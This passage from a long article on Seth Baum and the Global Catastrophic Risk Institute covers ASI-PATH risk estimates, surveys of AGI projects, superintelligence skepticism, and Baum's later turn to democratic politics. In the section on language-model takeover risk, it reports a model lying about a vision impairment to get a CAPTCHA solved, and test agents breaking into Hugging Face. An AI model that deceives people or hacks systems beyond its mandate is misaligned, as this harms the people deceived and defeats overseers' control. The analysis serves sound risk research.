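They set the other three conditions to 1, treating them as certain. Multiplying the probabilities in each expert's column gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.51 for Bostrom and 0.10 for Goertzel. For the three conditions not set to 1, the weighted probabilities are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.905, and their product is 0.25.

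The largest part of the gap between the two experts comes from the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals, for which Bostrom's figure is more than twice Goertzel's. Their dispute about deceptive AI, perhaps the more dramatic one, changes the result by only a fifth. This is partly because Baum and colleagues treated the detection of bad values as one small part of containment and assigned it a difference of only 0.1.

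Baum and colleagues, not Bostrom or Goertzel, chose these figures. They did so "with little effort", mainly to illustrate the method, and warned that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They thought 0.25 was probably too high, because the creation of a seed AI was far from certain. If it had a 10% chance, for example, the result would fall to 0.025. They also acknowledged that both experts could be wrong.

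The method is more useful for comparing safeguards. Baum and colleagues found that strict confinement makes an AI easier to contain but may also prevent it from learning human values. If confinement lowered the chance that containment fails from 0.5 to 0.3 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.7, the product of the two would rise from 0.20 to 0.21, so confinement would not reduce the risk. Whether real confinement would have this effect is unknown, and Baum and colleagues did not try to estimate it.

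Experts still disagree about whether such probabilities are worth producing. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for them and recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty. The same objection applies to ASI-PATH once it contains numbers, but not to its list of conditions, which readers can use to identify where they disagree without accepting any figure.

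### Counting the AGI projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) examined who was trying to build AGI, where they were and what they wanted it for. Earlier surveys of AGI research had compared technical designs. Baum searched the web and Google Scholar, read through the field's journal and conference proceedings, and followed up projects in previous surveys. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

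Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020), widening the search to include Crunchbase (a company database), GitHub (a code-sharing site) and readers' suggestions. They counted a project if it described itself as working on AGI or was trying to build something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also needed some visible activity in the previous three years.

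Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. There were too many deep learning groups to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

The new search found 72 projects in 37 countries. This looks like rapid growth, but Fitzgerald and colleagues also applied the wider search to 2017 and found that the first survey had missed at least 25 projects. The table uses their 2020 classification throughout:

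| | 2017, first search | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Aim to benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Aim to advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Military links | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The number of projects had hardly changed in three years, although private companies were replacing universities. Both surveys found that companies tended to promise benefits to humanity, while academics wanted to advance knowledge and paid less attention to safety. Most projects were in the United States or in countries allied with it.

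The military links were modest, mostly funding for basic research, often from US agencies. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for a major strategic advantage, but they could not rule out secret programmes. Their count of ten for 2017 doesn't match their list, which names nine.

These findings depend on what the projects chose to publish. Only three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 were in for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not determine any position on safety for more than half of the projects in 2020, though some of these may have worked on it privately.

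The counts also give equal weight to very different projects. Thirty of the 72 were small, typically with five full-time people or fewer, and some seemed to be one person's hobby. Only four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based projects to simulate the brain. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that a few large projects might account for much of the progress, but they did not try to measure which project was closest to building AGI.

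The surveys are now a record of the field before large language models transformed it. In late 2026 Anthropic, which does not appear in the 2020 survey, has the strongest public AI models along with OpenAI and Google, and Chinese companies have the best models that anyone can download. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for an AGI project at the Chinese company Alibaba and found none, but Alibaba now openly aims for superintelligence, as does Meta. The leading systems all use deep learning, and Fitzgerald and colleagues had recognized that their picture of the field would be substantially different if deep learning could lead to AGI.

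The Millennium Project, a group that studies the future, nevertheless repeated their figure of 72 in a submission to the United Nations.

### Doubt as a political tool

As more companies entered AGI research, it became possible that they would resist regulation. In 2018, Baum published two papers in the journal *Information* on how doubt and false claims about superintelligence could affect public policy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarizes the first paper. Superintelligence skepticism here means doubt that anyone will build superintelligence or that it deserves attention as a danger.

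Baum distinguished between intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, and politicized skepticism, which people express in public to achieve something else. His main precedent was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, when research linked smoking to cancer, the industry claimed that the science was unsettled and that governments should therefore not regulate tobacco. Other industries later did the same with acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. Enough doubt would delay regulation, so they did not need to prove that their products were safe.

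AI companies might have a similar motive if superintelligence became profitable. Baum identified another motive among academics. AI research had gone through several "winters", when grand predictions failed and funding dried up. In 1973, for example, a critical report led the British Science Research Council to slash its support. Researchers who remembered such periods might dismiss superintelligence to protect their field's reputation.

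Baum gave four reasons why the strategy could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco:

- The people who understand the technology best are often the people building it, so they have an interest in avoiding restrictions.
- Doubt about superintelligence was already common among computer scientists with no ties to industry, which would make it more persuasive.
- Nobody can safely test a technology whose mere existence might be catastrophic. Climate scientists can at least start from well-understood physics.
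- Companies such as Facebook and Google control much of the information the public sees.

He did not claim that such a campaign existed. In 2018 he knew of no advertising campaigns or other large spending by skeptics, and most of the debate was courteous. He saw only hints of politics, such as dismissive remarks by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Only two of the 45 projects in his first survey had dismissed concerns about safety. He also recognized that a company might instead express concern about AI to appear responsible and avoid regulation.

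Baum's remedies were mostly preventive. Skeptics could avoid events where others would use their words as a political tool, researchers could work towards a scientific consensus, and outsiders could encourage companies that had not yet settled on a policy to stay out of such campaigns. If false claims did spread, he advised people to begin with the correct information, warn readers before repeating a falsehood and explain what is true instead. According to his summary of the second paper, he argued there that preventing misinformation from spreading may be more effective than correcting it.

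Baum accepted that skeptics might be sincere or right, and he took no side on superintelligence itself. He also allowed that regulation might be counterproductive, in which case politicized doubt could do some good. But his definition depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, published a commentary arguing that AI was an incremental development and that scientists deserved the credit for discoveries attributed to machines. Later AI systems have needed much less human help, which weakens the argument but is not evidence of a hidden purpose.

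The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it appears. Cigarette companies disputed evidence about a product that millions of people already used, whereas in 2018 there was no superintelligence to study and no scientific consensus to deny. "Misinformation" is an even riskier label, because somebody has to decide which claims about a future technology are false. A company or activist could use it to dismiss honest critics, which would harm the open debate Baum wanted to protect.

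Events since then support only part of his argument. Experts remain deeply divided about superintelligence, as he expected, but doubt has not kept the subject out of politics. RAND Europe (2025) reported that AGI had moved "from speculation to the centre of political and strategic debate". A company that announces superintelligence as its goal also can't easily tell a government that the technology is impossible. It can still argue that the dangers are exaggerated or that its own designs are safe, and these tactics, which Baum had also considered, now seem more plausible.

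### Companies, camps and the values of AI

Baum also tried to reconcile two camps among people who study AI, one worried mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and the other about superintelligence. In another 2018 paper, he urged them to stop debating each other and pursue measures that would benefit both. Independent inspection of AI companies is one possible example, because it could reveal discrimination now and dangerous abilities later. Such measures give the camps a reason to cooperate on some policies, even though they still compete for money and attention and disagree about priorities. In 2020 he added that both had neglected the medium term.

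In 2021, Baum, Peter Cihon and Jonas Schuett published a paper on corporate governance, the ways in which people direct and control a company. They examined how nine types of actor could steer corporate AI towards the public interest, such as governments through regulation and employees by putting pressure on their own company. In a related paper that year, the three and Moritz Kleinaltenkamp recommended certification. Customers and officials usually can't see how a company develops its AI, but a certificate could show them whether it meets important standards.

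Rules for companies do not settle which values an AI should follow. In a 2020 paper, Baum objected to the popular answer of combining the views of everyone in society and aligning the AI with the result. He argued that this requires first deciding who belongs to society. He had raised the same problem with market discount rates in 2009.

In a 2025 paper, he added that people could manipulate the combined values, much as they manipulate voting systems. If an AI followed the majority of 100 people, 55 of whom preferred one policy and 45 another, someone could reverse the outcome by getting 11 of the 55 excluded.

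This is a good reason to protect the process, but not a decisive reason to abandon it. If developers choose the values themselves, a few people already control the result without having to manipulate a vote. Baum's criticism is stronger against the belief that combining opinions relieves developers of ethical choices.

In 2021 Baum and Andrea Owe, a colleague at GCRI, argued that AI ethics had generally neglected nonhumans, and they later criticized the slogan "AI for people" for the same reason. An AI aligned with human opinions, even honestly counted, would protect other species only as far as humans wanted it to.

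## A one-person institute and a turn to democratic politics, 2022 to 2026

GCRI began 2022 with its largest team and a research programme devoted mostly to AI. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Baum spent part of the year explaining the risk of nuclear escalation on social media, in an article for BBC Future and in conversations with journalists. He came to think that too few specialists in catastrophic risk spoke to the public. In GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), he wrote that public engagement should become a larger part of the institute's work, although he had not made a final decision.

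By 12 January 2023, Baum was calling this a "shift toward public scholarship" on his website. The first results were two newspaper articles about climate policy, one on housing in New York and the other on a highway expansion in New Jersey. After these, his list of publications shows no further commentary until April 2025.

McKenna Fitzgerald, the deputy director, and Andrea Owe left GCRI around the turn of the year, leaving only the two founders. In a January 2023 statement, GCRI acknowledged that its team now consisted of white men from very similar backgrounds and said it was unhappy about this.

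GCRI had been spending about $350,000 a year and had enough reserves to last until early 2024. Baum's CV, which lists only selected grants, shows none for 2023 and one for 2024, a $53,000 grant from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, who had given $257,000 in 2021.

In late 2024 Barrett became a senior technical advisor at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Baum explained that the government job meant Barrett could not continue as GCRI's director of research. Barrett stayed on as one of three senior advisors, but Baum was now the only member of the core team.

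Baum wrote in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), "I take full responsibility for this." He said the institute could have done a lot differently, but he also blamed a "siloed environment" that favored work on single risks over GCRI's work across all of them. He had made the same complaint about funders in 2015, and GCRI's grants partly support it, since its largest project-specific grants funded AI research. Silos are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cambridge's CSER has also worked across several risks in the same environment.

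Baum considered closing GCRI but continued because he still saw a need for an independent institute that works across all the risks. His research had continued while the institute shrank. He and colleagues surveyed 168 scientists about the origin of COVID-19, and he studied China and Western Australia as places that had kept the virus out unusually well. In a 2024 paper, he argued that uncertainty about the worst effects of climate change is a reason to count it as a global catastrophic risk.

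Baum resumed his public writing in the spring of 2025. On 1 May he announced a new GCRI website, with articles on AI, democracy, peace and the war in Ukraine. In October he launched two YouTube channels, one on the basics of global catastrophic risk and one for his own opinions.

Some profiles of Baum are out of date. The World Economic Forum's *Seth Baum* page still connects him with the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science, but according to his CV that affiliation ended in 2018. An affiliation with Columbia ended in 2016. According to Baum's *Bio*, he now sits on the advisory boards of CSER and the Tech Governance Project, a nonprofit that works on technology governance in Africa. He is also an associate editor of the journals *AI & Society* and *Science and Engineering Ethics*.

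He still runs GCRI's advising programme, which has supported more than 300 students and professionals over seven years. Anyone interested in catastrophic risk can send a short email to apply for advice and introductions. The institute spoke with 54 people in 2022 and 23 in 2024. About half of the 2023 participants wanted careers in AI governance, according to GCRI (2023).

### Could a language model take over?

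Baum and Barrett had built ASI-PATH, their fault tree for superintelligence, around a hypothetical machine. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, some commentators feared that existing large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing, might take over the world. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared the characteristics that an AI might need for a takeover with those the models had shown.

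He considered two routes to a takeover catastrophe, in which AI gains control of the world and causes catastrophic harm. A single system might rapidly increase its own abilities and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Or people might gradually hand over the economy and infrastructure to many connected systems, until they could no longer remove the automation without severe damage.

Baum identified seven relevant characteristics. He took the six capabilities from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and added dangerous goals:

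| Characteristic | What the AI would do | Baum's judgment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increase its own cognitive abilities | Far short; models improved themselves only in narrow domains |
| Strategizing | Plan towards distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Promising, but unreliable |
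| Hacking | Exploit security flaws to pursue its own goals | Far short; models served as tools for human hackers |
| Technology research | Develop technologies that give it power over people | Far short; models assisted human scientists |
| Economic productivity | Earn resources, or make human workers unnecessary | Promising, but with doubtful business models |
| Dangerous goals | Pursue aims that lead to a catastrophic takeover | Unresolved |

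He combined them in a simple formula:

risk = *P*(AI is able to take over) × *P*(catastrophic takeover, if it is able)

The first probability depends on the six capabilities and the second on the goals. Baum put no numbers into the formula because he thought the theory was too uncertain. He judged the first probability to be low, perhaps very low.

He gave strategizing the most weight in this judgment because he found it hard to imagine a takeover without it. In one test he cited, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 answered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". The model had apparently failed to plan the end of the sentence before writing the beginning.

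Models did better at deception. One claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out machines. In a game where one player secretly kills the others, more advanced models were more successful in the killer's role. Baum noted that a game is much easier to navigate than real social life.

Baum found the seventh characteristic harder to assess. A language model's basic objective is to choose the best next piece of text. More computing power could help it do this, and the task doesn't require humans to survive. But a model that only recognizes patterns in text may have no concept of seizing computers. Baum found limited reassurance in this, because a model with so little understanding of the world probably couldn't take over anyway. A better understanding could therefore raise both probabilities in his formula, and doubling each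 would quadruple the risk.

The paper found that models fell short on six characteristics and reached no conclusion about the seventh. Baum (2026) overstates this in *Greetings*, the July 2026 edition of his home page, when he writes that the models fell short on all seven.

Baum was less sure about future models. He suspected that deep learning, the method behind them, has fundamental limits, but he acknowledged that experts disagreed and that models had already surprised their makers. He also mentioned a forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. As of 2026, models are still improving quickly.

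Baum recommended watching the seven characteristics for warning signs, which could justify stronger measures, such as halting research until developers resolve the danger. Without such signs, he opposed extreme steps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a worldwide ban on more advanced models, with air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Baum objected that enforcing the ban could increase the risk of nuclear war, since both the United States and China have nuclear weapons and major AI developers.

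### What happened to the warning signs

In a commentary of 25 April 2025, Baum remained sceptical. He relied on the "bags of heuristics" theory that language models use a large collection of rules of thumb and have no coherent understanding of the world. If this is right, they would probably fail in unfamiliar situations, and a takeover would involve many. But a theory of how models work is weaker evidence about their abilities than their observed performance.

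The evidence on hacking has changed most clearly. The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks in half of their attempts, up from one in ten in early 2024, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the report of that name. *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin published by the Bank for International Settlements in July 2026, concludes that the most advanced models make attacks faster, larger and more complex. It says the models also help defenders, but the costs might favour attackers. These views are not necessarily the bank's. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* gives a similar near-term forecast.

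In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike the earlier developments, this break-in cannot be described as human hackers using a better tool.

Two years earlier, Baum had discounted the danger from hacking because models did not hack autonomously for their own purposes, such as escaping their developers' limits. OpenAI's agents carried out an attack themselves, which calls that reason into question. However, a break-in during a test does not by itself show that the agents had their own purposes.

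The incident was still very far from a takeover. Breaking into one platform doesn't show that the agents could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down. But the break-in undermines one of Baum's main reasons for thinking the risk is low. AI also does a growing share of the research at leading companies, which weakens his judgment on intelligence amplification. His list has held up better than his conclusions, because he used it to identify in advance the kind of event that should change people's minds.

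Baum's own assessment changed less. In April 2026 he described the past year of AI as one of mixed progress and proposed a strategy suited to difficult US politics. In July he published a commentary on recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response. On his home page that month, he still called an imminent AI takeover unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty".

### Experts and citizens

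Since 2025 Baum has written more commentaries about American politics than about AI. He sees two fundamental threats to the United States, extreme catastrophe and the loss of its democratic system, and believes that the 2024 election and the Trump administration increased both. But he traces many of the problems to around the 1970s. He says Americans became more individualistic and more accepting of inequality in that period, took less part in civic life and lost faith in government solutions, while politics grew more corrupt.

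He includes his own profession in the criticism. Risk experts usually give technical advice directly to officials and try to remain politically neutral. Baum still values well-informed policy, but he argues that this approach leaves out ordinary citizens and builds no organized group that could push back when officials make bad decisions. He concluded that his career had "in some respects, contributed to the decline of democracy".

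The description fits much of GCRI's record. Baum had addressed government representatives in Vienna about nuclear war, and the Department of Homeland Security had funded some of the institute's research. As late as 2022, its outreach included work on an AI governance standard for a professional engineering association and on voluntary guidance from a US standards agency. It is much less clear that such advice measurably harmed democracy, since GCRI was tiny and an expert who advises an official doesn't prevent anyone else from organizing.

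Baum now wants experts to help citizens organize so they can elect better politicians, press them to adopt better policies and build the local institutions that carry those policies out. Technical knowledge would still matter, because it can inform what people fight for.

He developed the argument in seven articles between April 2025 and July 2026. They cover the decline of public participation, the influence of money, the record of campaigns with and without citizen involvement, and how people build political power. In one he criticized "abundance", a movement that wants government to build more by removing procedural obstacles. In another he proposed "democratic welfarism" as a successor to neoliberalism, the market-oriented politics that replaced the New Deal order.

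This was partly a return to old interests. As a student, Baum had written newspaper columns about two-party politics and a magazine article called "Beyond voting", and in 2011 and 2012 he had published short pieces on American democracy.

He supports his case with three examples:

- **Nuclear weapons.** In the 1980s, Americans across the country campaigned for arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union. Baum credits them with helping to end the Cold War and perhaps preventing a nuclear war.
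- **Climate change.** Advocates in the 2010s failed with a narrow strategy of working through insiders, then succeeded after they involved the grassroots.
- **Data centres.** Local opposition is now changing policy and hurting the business of AI companies.

The examples make it plausible that citizens matter, but their influence is hard to separate from other causes. The nuclear campaign coincided with a change of leadership in the Soviet Union. The climate case is similar, because renewable energy became much cheaper during the same decade. A fair test would also have to include large movements that achieved little.

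A more serious objection comes from Baum's own view of nuclear power. He thinks public opposition to it is harmful and stems from mistaken beliefs about the risks of different energy sources. In 2015 he urged Japan to restart more reactors so that it could phase out coal. Citizens who opposed nuclear power organized effectively and, in his view, made the world more dangerous. Public participation moves policy toward what the participants believe, even when they are mistaken, so it can't by itself ensure that policy reduces risk.

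Baum answers that experts should inform the campaigns. That may help, but someone still has to decide which popular movements rest on errors, and on nuclear power Baum decides this himself, as an expert. An analyst who joins a campaign may also lose the trust of officials and citizens on the other side. Governments of different parties can use neutral advice, a democratic advantage to which he gives little weight.

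It is also uncertain whether people will organize around catastrophic risk at all. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a protest with a petition. In February 2026, about 300 people in London attended the largest protest ever held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a planned data centre. Signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest, so the numbers exaggerate the difference, but the difference is in the same direction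 as in the message test.

Baum had anticipated part of this problem in a 2015 paper, where he argued that people can do a lot to prevent catastrophes without appealing to the distant future, if advocates start with concerns that decision-makers already have. In January 2026 he discussed research showing that many Americans already consider the status quo catastrophic. A coalition concerned about jobs, electricity bills and children could win rules that also make AI safer. But it could also win a local ban that moves a data centre to the next county, which would not reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Baum's strategy works best where the same measure would meet a popular demand and reduce a catastrophic risk, and experts would have to find those cases.

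### Militaries and the cosmos

In 2026 Baum also returned to war and peace, writing about nuclear escalation in Ukraine and about the Iran war. He saw the Iran war as an example of terrible decision-making with consequences for nuclear proliferation, AI and climate change. In March he assembled experts for a symposium on the merits of world peace and practical ways to pursue it.

In a report dated August 2026, Baum and four colleagues extend GCRI's approach of studying global catastrophic risks together to militaries. Armed forces can cause catastrophes by fighting, but they also develop technologies, affect the environment, operate in outer space and help to manage disasters. Their effect on these risks may therefore differ from one activity to another.

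His most speculative work of the year is "Earth-Cosmos Binary", a paper in the April issue of *Futures*. Baum asks what humanity should do if it became able to reshape the universe. His rough proposal is to keep Earth and its surroundings much as they are and transform everything else in whatever way is morally best. Earth is such a small part of the cosmos that sparing it would sacrifice very little value, even for someone who, like Baum, counts value equally wherever it occurs.
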